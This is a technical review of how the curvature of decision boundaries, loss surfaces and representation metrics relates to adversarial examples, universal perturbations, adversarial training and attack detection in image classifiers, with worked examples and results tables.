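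This is good evidence that boundaries are nearly flat in random directions, but it doesn't rule out high curvature in a few directions. The curvature in a random tangent direction is a weighted average of all the principal curvatures. For example, if ten of 3,071 principal curvatures equal 1 and the rest are zero, the curvature in a random tangent direction averages about 0.003.

### Few curved directions, mostly bending away

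In their 2017 paper, Fawzi and colleagues measured the individual principal curvatures of the decision boundary at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. Most of the curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones dominated, so on average the boundary bent away from the image.

The choice of boundary points may contribute to this asymmetry. The nearest point is likely to be where the boundary bulges towards the image, and such a bulge has negative curvature. The limit of 1/ρ also applies only to positive curvature. The bias therefore describes the boundary where attacks cross it and may not hold elsewhere.

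Other experiments on the shape of the regions are consistent with negative curvature. A convex region contains every mixture of its points, and its boundary never has negative curvature as seen from inside. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a random mixture of two images that a network labels alike kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it. The regions therefore aren't convex, but they do seem to be connected. For 1,000 pairs of points in each of three settings, the researchers always found a path that kept the same label at every point they checked, even when one end was an adversarial image or altered noise. *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, a later version of the paper by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, reports that these paths were on average only 0.01% longer than the straight line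 between their endpoints.

The boundary curved in much the same directions near different images. The researchers collected the most curved directions for 100 training images, extracted the directions these had in common, and measured the boundary near 1,000 new images. It was far more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. As images, the leading directions are small patches of stripes, similar to the edge detectors in the early layers of many vision networks.

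The first 200 shared directions span about 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions. Noise confined to them changed LeNet's labels far more often than equally strong noise orthogonal to them. When projected onto this subspace, adversarial perturbations kept 64% of their length for LeNet and 60% for NiN, compared with 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two images. For LeNet, 64% of the length is about 41% of the squared length, so by that measure most of the perturbation lies outside the subspace.

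Differences between images overlap little with the subspace, which also bears on the dispute over non-robust features. It suggests that perturbations don't simply follow the directions in which images differ most, since they would then be expected to overlap with the subspace about as little. They could still follow faint features, which contribute little to the difference between two images.

### Universal perturbations

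If the boundary has a similar shape around many images, one perturbation may change the labels of all of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one by going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change an image's label, they added the smallest extra step that changed it, then brought the total back within a size limit.

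The perturbations were built from 10,000 ImageNet training images and limited to 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale in the ℓ∞ norm. On 50,000 images not used to build them, they changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks they targeted. A perturbation made from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The perturbation made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks.

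Fine-tuning one network on images with universal perturbations reduced the success rate of a newly computed perturbation only from 93.7% to 76.2%. Each network has many different universal perturbations. Five computed for GoogLeNet were nearly at right angles to one another, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compares a flat and a curved model of the decision boundary as explanations for universal perturbations. In the flat model, the boundary near each image is a plane, and the normals of all these planes lie close to an m-dimensional subspace. There is then a single perturbation that fools the classifier on all but a fraction δ of images, and its length is at most about √(em)/δ times the distance to the boundary, where e ≈ 2.718. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m = 9, so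 fooling 80% of images takes a perturbation at most 25 times as long as that distance. The normals of deep networks span many more dimensions, which makes the bound too large to explain the small perturbations that succeed in practice. The bound also assumes that the attacker can choose, for each image, whether to add or subtract the perturbation.

In the curved explanation, there is an m-dimensional subspace in which the boundary bends towards most images, with a curvature of at least κ in most directions. Moving a distance t along such a direction brings the boundary closer by ½κt², whether the attacker adds or subtracts the perturbation, so a single vector can work for images on which a flat boundary would require opposite signs. With distances measured in units of ρ, the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation no longer than

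√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

For κ = 0.1, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, this is 5.3 times the distance to the boundary, or slightly more if the curvature condition fails for some directions. Random noise on CIFAR-10 would need to be about 55 times that distance. The theorem also predicts that random vectors from the subspace are universal perturbations, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that making them this way works very well on deep networks.

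Their explanation requires positive curvature, but the average curvature near images is negative. Both can be true because the theorem requires only a few dozen strongly positive directions, which hardly change an average over thousands. However, Fawzi and colleagues' experiment on shared directions compared only the magnitudes of curvatures, so it can't show by itself that the boundary bends towards the images along those directions.

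The features a network uses may be an equally good explanation. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes work by Jetley and colleagues in which the directions that give a network its accuracy were also the ones that made it vulnerable. It also describes Zhang and colleagues' finding that the logits of an image with a universal perturbation resemble those of the perturbation alone more than those of the clean image. This would explain why universal perturbations push most images into a few dominant classes, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed for GoogLeNet.

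### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

Universal perturbations are directions that many images share. Paiton and colleagues instead looked for independent directions that lead from a single image to a nearby boundary. They searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly for the shortest one at right angles to all those already found. They stopped at 50 directions, which they reached for all 100 of their CIFAR-10 test images. The search is approximate, so the true distances to the boundary could be shorter.

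They compared two copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table gives the share of the 100 images whose label changes within a certain ℓ2 distance along the first and the tenth direction. These shares are calculated from the accuracies they report.

| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
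|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

For the ordinary network, the perturbation along the tenth direction was only moderately longer than the one along the first. Perturbations became visible around the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only after the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

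An entirely linear classifier could not produce these counts. With ten classes, it has nine flat boundaries around an image. Leaving aside the limits on pixel values, the search's directions would span the normals of these boundaries after at most nine steps, and every remaining direction would run parallel to the boundaries and never reach one. For the search to find 50 directions, the boundary must bend towards the image somewhere, or the network must have several separate pieces of boundary with the same class.

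Paiton and colleagues also measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions within each subspace. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, with only occasional places where the boundary was much farther away between two axes than along them. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions, contrary to an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that such examples are isolated. However, Paiton and colleagues left out up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one, because the boundary in those directions lay outside the valid range of pixel values. The boundary is probably farthest away in the omitted directions, so the averages make it look closer than it is.

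Earlier counts have a different problem. A 2017 method by Tramèr and colleagues constructs perturbations at right angles to one another, then clips every pixel to the valid range, which changes their directions. For example, if two pixels are black (value 0), the perturbations (0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) are at right angles, but clipping turns the first into (0.1, 0), which is at 45° to the second. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST digits, no pair of clipped vectors was exactly at right angles. They found the same problem in a 2018 study by He and colleagues, which measured distances along 784 random directions.

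Clipping doesn't necessarily make the earlier counts wrong, because vectors that aren't at right angles can still be independent. But it makes the counts harder to interpret, because 25 vectors that point in similar directions cover much less of the space than 25 at right angles. The problem is especially bad for MNIST, where most pixels are at or near the limits. Even with a search that respected the limits, Paiton and colleagues found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits. Both kinds of count differ from the local intrinsic dimension, which depends on how neighbouring data points are spaced and not on the boundary.

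### What training does to the boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in ELU versions of the two ResNet-50 networks, using 50 images and the first ten directions for each. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In the ordinary network their mean was usually negative, as in the 2017 results on much smaller networks. The adversarially trained network had a flatter boundary, both where attacks cross it and between pairs of test images.

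The boundary was more curved at the points that attacks reach than between two test images. It was also more curved within subspaces of adversarial directions than within random subspaces, where the two networks differed less. Averaging principal curvatures in random directions would produce this result.

The type of training affected the distance to the decision boundary more than the network's design did. Paiton and colleagues repeated the distance measurements on WideResNet-70-16, a larger network, with and without adversarial training. The two ordinary networks had similar distances. With adversarial training, the WideResNet had larger distances than the ResNet-50, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest, but this difference was much smaller than the one between ordinary and adversarial training.

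The evidence on curvature is more limited. Measuring it takes so much computation that the WideResNet measurements cover only 10 images, with eight directions each. Both network designs belong to the same family, and each CIFAR-10 network came from a single training run. The argument that one run was enough relies on MNIST, where five runs per training method differed little. The results on MNIST were broadly similar to those on CIFAR-10, though the adversarially trained MNIST network had more curvature within the adversarial subspaces.

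Adversarial training also changed which classes lay nearby. Among the first 50 directions, it made the mix of wrong labels more even for eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50, but for only six of ten on WideResNet. Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between being close in input space and being similar in meaning.

These experiments show that robust networks have flatter boundaries, but they don't show that flatness causes the robustness, because adversarial training both flattens the boundary and moves it away from images. Moving a flat boundary closer to the data would make the network easier to attack without changing the boundary's curvature.

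### Detecting adversarial examples from the sign

The curvature of the decision boundary is a property of the network rather than of any one input, but its sign depends on which side of the boundary the input is on. If the boundary usually bends away from natural images, it should bend towards an input that has just crossed it.

Fawzi and colleagues turned this into a detector. It draws random directions v, computes vᵀPHPv/|∇F| at the input itself, and averages over these directions and all the other classes. This is faster than the ideal method of finding the nearest boundary point and averaging its principal curvatures. The detector flags the input as adversarial if the average exceeds a threshold close to zero. It needs no adversarial examples for training. The class with the largest positive curvature serves as a guess at the original label.

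Using an unnormalised gradient would multiply the second derivative along the normal by (1 − |∇F|²)², when the correct factor is zero. For a gradient of length 10, the factor is 9,801, so this one term could outweigh the other 3,071 in the average.

They tested the idea against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the mean curvature had the expected sign for 97% of clean images and 96% of perturbed images with LeNet, and for 94% and 93% with NiN. (The two signs are swapped in their table headings relative to the text.) On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet at the best threshold. With the threshold at zero, it recovered the original label of 92% of perturbed images for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19.

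DeepFool is the most favourable case for this detector, because it stops almost exactly at the boundary. When Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times as long, detection on GoogLeNet became less accurate. Farther from the crossing point, the curvature measured at the input no longer describes the piece of boundary that the attack crossed, and a different piece may be closer. Fawzi and colleagues suggest combining the detector with others that work better on larger perturbations. But an attacker who knows about the detector can move the input a little farther past the boundary, or pick, from the many directions available, one in which the mean curvature stays negative. The detector may also have a weaker signal on an adversarially trained network, where the flatter boundary brings the mean curvature closer to zero on both sides.

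## Curvature of the loss surface

Attacks such as FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, so researchers have also measured how sharply the loss bends around an image. This curvature can be large where that of the decision boundary is close to zero, and vice versa, but the two are easy to confuse because adversarial training lowers both.

### The input Hessian

The input Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L with respect to the input, with ∂²L/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ in row i and column j. (In the previous section, H held the second derivatives of a difference between logits.) Along a unit vector v, the slope of the loss changes at the rate vᵀHv. The maximum of this rate over all directions is ν, the largest eigenvalue of H.

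The loss can curve sharply even when the decision boundary is flat. Suppose a linear classifier with two classes favours the correct one by a logit difference of w·x, so its loss is log(1 + exp(−w·x)). The Hessian of the loss with respect to x is H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is the probability of the correct class. On the boundary p is ½, so the largest eigenvalue of H is ν = |w|²/4, which is 100 if |w| = 20. Multiplying w by 10 raises ν to 10,000 without moving the boundary.

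For the reverse case, let the logit difference be a(r² − |x|²) with a > 0. The boundary is then a sphere of radius r, whose curvature is 1/r for any a. On this sphere, one eigenvalue of H is a + a²r² and the rest are a. If r = 0.1 and a = 0.001, the curvature of the boundary is 10 and that of the loss is about 0.001.

For a network with more layers, the chain rule splits H into two terms:

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ)∇²zₖ

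Here J contains the first derivatives of the logits, and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ depends only on the vector p of softmax probabilities. In a ReLU network the logits are piecewise linear, so the second term is zero almost everywhere and H does not capture the creases between the linear pieces. The remaining term depends on the slopes of the logits and on the network's confidence, and it shrinks to zero as one probability approaches 1.

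### How curvature shortens an attack

Let g be the length of the gradient at x. If the gradient points along the top eigenvector of H, a step of length r in that direction raises the loss by about gr + ½νr². An attacker who needs to raise it by c must therefore move

r = (g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = c = 1, this distance is 1 for ν near 0, 0.36 for ν = 10 and 0.13 for ν = 100. With two classes, the label changes when the loss exceeds log 2, about 0.69, so c is 0.69 minus the current loss.

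Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that if the quadratic approximation holds, no successful perturbation is shorter than this r, whatever the gradient's direction. Replacing g with the gradient's component along the top eigenvector gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. In their ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. At a cosine of 0.43, the shortest successful perturbation in the example has a length between 0.36 and 0.41 for ν = 10, and between 1 and 2.3 for ν near 0.

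They present their result as surprising because Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. The formula is consistent with both views. When ν is 0, r = c/g, so a perfectly linear loss is easy to attack if its gradient is large. Positive curvature makes the attack even easier.

The quadratic approximation is poor for images that a network classifies with confidence, because the loss is almost flat around the image and turns upwards only near the boundary. For the linear classifier above, with |w| = 100 and an image 0.1 from the boundary, the formula gives r = 1.7, which is 17 times the true distance. Multiplying all logits by ten raises the estimate to about 6 × 10¹⁸, although the true distance is still 0.1.

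### Measuring and penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated H from the change in the gradient over a small step:

Hz ≈ [∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)] / h

A step of finite length h also picks up the creases within that distance. This method was applied to 100 test images, before and after the network had 20 epochs of extra training on DeepFool examples. In the original network a few eigenvalues were large and most were near zero, and the extra training greatly reduced the large ones. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 56.9% under a 20-step PGD attack and from 38.0% to 61.0% under the single-step FGSM attack. The gap between the two attacks shrank from 38 percentage points to 4. This is consistent with a nearly linear loss, on which one step lowers accuracy almost as much as twenty.

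To find out whether low curvature causes robustness, they trained networks to have it. A natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of |Hz|² over random normal vectors z. (*Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) uses this sum to study which training images a network memorises.) Their regulariser, CURE, saves time by using only one direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1, because curvature tends to be high there:

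penalty = |∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)|²

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE raised accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 36.3% for ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a WideResNet. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%. With CURE, clean accuracy fell from around 95% to 81.2% and 83.1%, about as much as with adversarial training. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on the CURE networks and measured 33.70% and 38.50%, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. All of these scores are well below the best entries on RobustBench, which now exceed 73%.

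CURE may be closer to adversarial training than the word "curvature" suggests, depending on its step length h. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used h = 1.5 and reported a pixel range of 0 to 255, on which this step would change each value by only 0.03. The range was more probably 0 to 1, where the same step changes each value by about 7/255, nearly the maximum the attack allows. If so, CURE compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at something close to an FGSM example.

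### Local linearity in current training methods

If H is small throughout the region an attacker can reach, the loss is nearly linear there. Several training methods penalise departures from linearity directly. One, by Qin and colleagues (2019), scored 52.84% in Croce and Hein's tests, well above CURE, though the tested networks differ in design.

More recent work mostly uses such penalties to repair adversarial training on FGSM examples, which needs only one attack step per image but often ends in catastrophic overfitting, where robustness to stronger attacks suddenly disappears. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network with 38.17% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 3/255 and 91.33% at 5/255, but only 0.19% under PGD at 3/255. Training had lowered the loss near the points where the FGSM step landed but left it high between those points and the original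 images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early sign of this distortion: a few training examples lower the loss even though they were made to raise it.

Teymourian and colleagues compared two linearity penalties under AutoAttack. GradAlign penalises differences in gradient direction between points within the perturbation budget, and ELLE penalises nonlinearity in the loss between sampled points. Their method, SORA, estimates curvature from gradients that training already computes and shortens the attack step when curvature is high. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. PathMNIST is a medical image dataset.

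| Training method | CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| FGSM with random start | 42.48 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| FGSM with stronger noise (N-FGSM) | 43.95 | 45.26 | 1.90 |
| GradAlign | 42.49 | 43.63 | 0.77 |
| ELLE | 40.63 | 16.89 | 34.60 |
| SORA | 43.83 | 44.96 | 35.54 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.15 | 47.17 | 50.70 |

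GradAlign adds nothing where a random start already prevents the collapse. On the WideResNet it prevents a collapse, but stronger noise does too, with slightly better results. ELLE's average there is low because its penalty often overflowed and ruined the run. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, part of the gap to PGD is a trade-off with clean accuracy, which is 83.7% for ELLE, 82.4% for GradAlign and 79.4% for PGD. Still, neither penalty matches ten-step training in any column. The comparison doesn't include CURE.

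*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations for a network's outputs, found that curvature penalties make training about four times slower than standard training. Ten-step adversarial training is slower still and needs about eleven times as many passes through the network as standard training does.

### Whether low curvature causes robustness

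Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works because it lowers curvature. Their claim could mean that robustness requires low curvature, or that low curvature is enough to produce it.

Within the quadratic approximation, robustness requires low curvature. An attacker can move either way along the top eigenvector, and in at least one direction the gradient doesn't lower the loss, so a step of length r raises the loss by at least ½νr². With two classes, an image can withstand every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 only if ν is below about 5.5. But this limit applies only to curvature that persists across the full range of allowed perturbations. Adding 0.001 · cos(1000t) to the loss, where t is the position along some direction, creates curvatures of up to 1,000 but never changes the loss by more than 0.002. A robust network can therefore have a large H at a single point.

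Catastrophic overfitting is evidence for the requirement at the larger scale. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the cosine between the gradients before and after the attack step, which falls as curvature rises. In one training run, the cosine began to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and under PGD visibly separated, which marks the loss of robustness.

Low curvature isn't enough, however. A linear loss with a steep gradient is easy to attack, and a confident network can have almost no gradient or curvature at an image that lies close to the boundary. Croce and Hein's tests include a network by Pang and colleagues that kept 89.48% accuracy against an attack on the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% against an attack on a different loss. For a correctly classified image, the basic form of this second loss is

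−(z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ are the three highest logits in order. Multiplying all the logits by a constant cancels out, so a network can't make this gradient vanish by scaling up its outputs. The CURE networks don't seem to have this problem. SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients, left the WideResNet with 44.5% accuracy, whereas PGD with 100 steps reduced it to 41.1%.

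Ignoring the gradient can also invalidate a guarantee. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a robustness certificate based on the flatness of the loss with respect to a network's last layer, which is related to the input Hessian but distinct from it. At a minimum of the training loss, only the average gradient over all examples has to be zero, but the certificate assumes that the gradient is zero for each example. For one example, the certificate underestimated the increase in loss by a factor of more than 210.

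CURE is the best evidence that low curvature is more than a by-product, because it penalises changes in the gradient and still produces much of the robustness of adversarial training. It doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, though, because halving both gradients in the penalty cuts the penalty to a quarter. A network can therefore reduce the penalty partly by having smaller gradients, which also increase the perturbation an attack needs in the formula above. The CURE network's eigenvalues were very similar to those of the adversarially fine-tuned network, yet CURE was less robust than full adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings may explain the difference. Curvature at the scale of the perturbation budget probably contributes to vulnerability, but how much it matters depends on the size of the gradient and on how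 far the loss has to rise.

### Detecting attacks from loss curvature

Fawzi and colleagues' detector uses the sign of the boundary's curvature. Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, instead use the size of the loss Hessian. They sum the absolute values of its entries, once for the input and once for each of 12 internal layers. To save time, they compute only the term JᵀSJ, which doesn't depend on the true label. This should be exact at almost every input for their network, a VGG16 with ReLU units, though they call it an approximation.

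They fitted an anomaly detector to these 13 numbers using only clean CIFAR-10 images, then tested it on eight attacks, with an overall AUC of 86.0%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal variance, catching 95% of attacks at that AUC would mean flagging more than half of all clean images. A second set of features, which measures an image along the directions in which clean images vary least, had an AUC of 88.5% alone. Adding the input Hessian raised this to 93.6%, and adding the 12 layers as well raised it to 94.9%.

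The combined detector detected PGD almost perfectly, but its AUC was only 84.6% for DeepFool and 82.5% for an attack that changes a single pixel. Its AUC of 98.9% for AutoAttack is less impressive because Cheng and colleagues ran that attack at a budget of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255, and most of the other detectors they tested also scored above 95% on it. They also searched over detector settings and reported the best results, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

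Because S shrinks as the network becomes more confident, the Hessian score partly measures uncertainty. It can be high for a clean image classified with low confidence and low for an adversarial example misclassified with high confidence. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) reports an AUC of about 92% on MNIST for a related score, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in the network's weights rather than its input.

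## Curvature of the representation and of paths through it

A network changes the distances between inputs as it turns them into representations and then into class probabilities. Researchers describe this change with tools from Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces. Their basic tool, the pullback metric, measures stretching. A space can stretch a great deal without bending, yet several papers call this metric a curvature.

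### Measuring length through the network

At an input x, let J be the matrix of first derivatives of some layer's output. A small change δ in the input moves that output by about Jδ. If the matrix G defines squared length in the output space, the squared length of the movement is

(Jδ)ᵀG(Jδ) = δᵀ(JᵀGJ)δ

The pullback metric JᵀGJ measures each input change by the length of the movement it causes in the representation. For Euclidean distances between representations, G is the identity and the metric is JᵀJ. Suppose a layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁, x₂/2). Then JᵀJ is diagonal with entries 9 and 0.25, so an input change of 0.1 has length 0.3 along the first axis and 0.05 along the second.

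This metric is the same at every input, so the surface stays flat, like a rubber sheet stretched evenly. Intrinsic curvature depends on how the metric varies from point to point, and one can compute it from distances measured within the surface. On a sphere of radius r it is 1/r², the product of the two principal curvatures. A rolled-up sheet of paper has zero intrinsic curvature, because rolling doesn't change distances within the paper.

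The pullback metric is exact only for infinitely small changes. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, tested how far its predictions hold by moving images in random directions and comparing the actual squared movement of the representation with the predicted one. In every trained network, the two agreed for small changes. For larger changes, the ratio of actual to predicted movement rose above one, peaked, and then fell. Untrained networks and a network that had memorised random labels showed no such peak.

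Adversarial training moved the peak to changes 10 to 30 times larger, mainly because the predicted squared movement was about 2,000 times smaller. Some of that reduction could come from the arbitrary scale of a layer's units. The position of the peak is better evidence because the scale cancels out of the ratio. The shift suggests that a robust network stays close to its linear approximation over longer distances, although the test covered random directions, not adversarial ones.

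### The Fisher metric

For a classifier, G can measure how much two sets of class probabilities differ. This gives the Fisher information metric,

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ (∇ log pₖ)(∇ log pₖ)ᵀ

where the gradients are with respect to the input. For a small change δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities at x and at x + δ, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

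With two classes and a linear classifier, the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, derive the metric on p itself, which is G = 1/(p(1 − p)). Since the gradient of p is p(1 − p)w, the pullback is

F = JᵀGJ = p(1 − p)wwᵀ

This metric is the same matrix as the loss Hessian of the linear classifier in the previous section. It has rank one, so only the component of a change along w contributes to its length. Its one nonzero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)|w|², is largest at the decision boundary. If |w| = 20, the eigenvalue falls from 100 at the boundary to about 4 where p = 0.99. Yet the boundary is flat, and the metric has no intrinsic curvature because it measures length along only one direction. The coordinate 2 arcsin √p gives that length directly and runs from 0 to π however large w is.

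For any number of classes, F equals JᵀSJ, the first term of the loss Hessian, where J now holds the derivatives of the logits. In a ReLU network, the remaining term is zero at almost every input, so F equals the full Hessian there. The same matrix then describes both how the graph of the loss bends, as a Hessian, and how strongly the output responds to a change in the input, as a metric.

Some papers blur this distinction. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes F as representing the curvature of the manifold of output distributions. For three or more classes, that manifold is curved, but its curvature is the same for every network. Replacing each probability pₖ with 2√pₖ turns Fisher length into ordinary length. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the new coordinates lie on a sphere of radius 2, whose intrinsic curvature is ¼.

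This carries over to the input space. If there are K classes and every direction along a smooth surface of K − 1 dimensions changes the output, the pullback metric makes each small piece of that surface an exact copy of a piece of the sphere. The surface's intrinsic curvature is therefore ¼ for every image and every network, even if the eigenvalues of F differ by a factor of a million.

Zhang and colleagues propose the largest eigenvalue of F as a measure of robustness that needs no attack. Their upper bound for it, max pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the square of J's largest singular value, is too low by a factor of 2, because with two classes the largest eigenvalue of S is 2p(1 − p). They interpret a small eigenvalue of F at a confidently classified image as a sign of stability, but F, like the loss Hessian, depends on the scale of the logits. With |w| = 20, multiplying the logits by ten lowers the eigenvalue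 at the image with p = 0.99 from about 4 to 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ without moving the boundary. They rank network designs by theoretical upper bounds, with DenseNet121 the least robust and the vision transformer ViT-B-16 the most, but acknowledge that the order for trained networks can differ.

### Directions that leave the output unchanged

The output probabilities of a ten-class classifier sum to 1, so its Fisher metric has rank at most nine. In CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional input space, at least 3,063 independent directions therefore have length zero, which makes the metric degenerate. Tron and colleagues join these directions into surfaces called leaves, on which the network's output is constant. With two classes, the decision boundary is the leaf where both have probability ½.

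The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the direction in which a small step changes the output most. If the leaves bend, this direction turns along the way, so a long straight step is no longer the best one. Tron and colleagues compared one step with two shorter ones, recomputing the metric in between. They first used a small network trained on the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The second step raised the share of changed labels by at most about half a percentage point over the whole input square, and by almost one point near its centre, where the direction turns most.

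On MNIST, the two-step perturbation did better at every reported budget. The advantage was small at small budgets, where one straight step is accurate enough, and largest at medium ones. According to the paper, both approximations break down at the largest budgets.

These gains show that the best direction changes with position, but they aren't evidence about intrinsic curvature. In the XOR example, the metric has rank one, so it has no intrinsic curvature. For that example, Tron and colleagues plot the angle through which the gradient turns as one follows it. The MNIST network uses ReLU units, so its leaves are flat pieces joined at creases, like its decision boundary. An attack that takes two ordinary gradient steps would also benefit from the gradient's change in direction, but the comparison doesn't include one.

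### Detecting attacks with Fisher eigenvalues

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, used the eigenvalues of F at the input as a detection score. They first took each of 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and measured the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed its label. The length of this perturbation fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue.

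The two-class linear classifier gives the same relation. For a confidently classified image at distance ρ from the boundary, the eigenvalue is about |w|² exp(−|w|ρ), so its logarithm decreases linearly with ρ. In this model, the eigenvalue contains no more information about ρ than the difference between the two logits, which takes much less computation.

Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to detect adversarial examples from the 20 largest eigenvalues. With ten classes, at least 11 of these must be zero apart from rounding error. The training data contained clean images, images with random noise and adversarial examples. The table gives its AUC in percent, next to that of a detector combining two earlier scores, kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty.

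| Attack | MNIST, Fisher | MNIST, earlier scores | CIFAR-10, Fisher | CIFAR-10, earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96.1 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 76.4 |
| One step towards a chosen class | 98.5 | 95.8 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| Optimisation-based | 95.7 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 93.8 |
| Iterated gradient steps | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Step along the top Fisher eigenvector | 93.1 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 93.5 |

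The Fisher detector did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Its weakest result was an AUC of 80.2%. If the scores for clean and adversarial images were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with that AUC would have to flag about two thirds of clean images to detect 95% of adversarial images. On MNIST, a detector trained on one attack and tested on another had an AUC between 89.5% and 98.6%. Zhao and colleagues report no such test for CIFAR-10, no comparison with the network's own confidence, and no attack designed to evade the detector.

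They explain the detection by showing that eigenvalues rise along the direction of an attack. For the linear classifier, the eigenvalue rises up to the boundary and falls beyond it, so an attack that moves an image to the same distance on the other side leaves the eigenvalue unchanged. Deep networks don't have this symmetry, and the random forest can also detect unusually small eigenvalues. Still, an attacker who controls the confidence of the wrong answer has considerable influence over this score, as with Cheng and colleagues' Hessian score.

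### Curvature that emerges in training

Unlike the Fisher metric on the outputs, the metric of a hidden layer can have intrinsic curvature that depends on what the network has learned. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) studies this on a constructed manifold. The network receives the cosine and sine of two angles, so the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-like surface that can have zero intrinsic curvature in four dimensions. Each angle counts as 1 or 0 depending on which half of its circle it lies in, and the network must compute XOR or another logical function of the two values.

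In a network with four hidden units, training stretched the representation near the borders between the halves and compressed it elsewhere. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) shows the same stretching around the class boundaries in a simpler network whose inputs lie on a circle.

In this network, curvature was highest near the centres of the classes, where the angles are 90° or 270°, far from where the metric was largest. The network had learned to ignore the cosines, because with these borders the class depends only on the sines. As an angle passes 90°, its sine starts to fall, so the representation folds back on itself. The metric nearly vanishes at the fold, and the intrinsic curvature becomes extremely large.

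Brandon and colleagues then added random noise to the angles during training. As the noise increased, the curvature near the class centres fell, and it became negative once the noise passed a certain level. The stretching at the borders weakened, and the network's output changed more gradually there, closely matching the correct probabilities for noisy angles.
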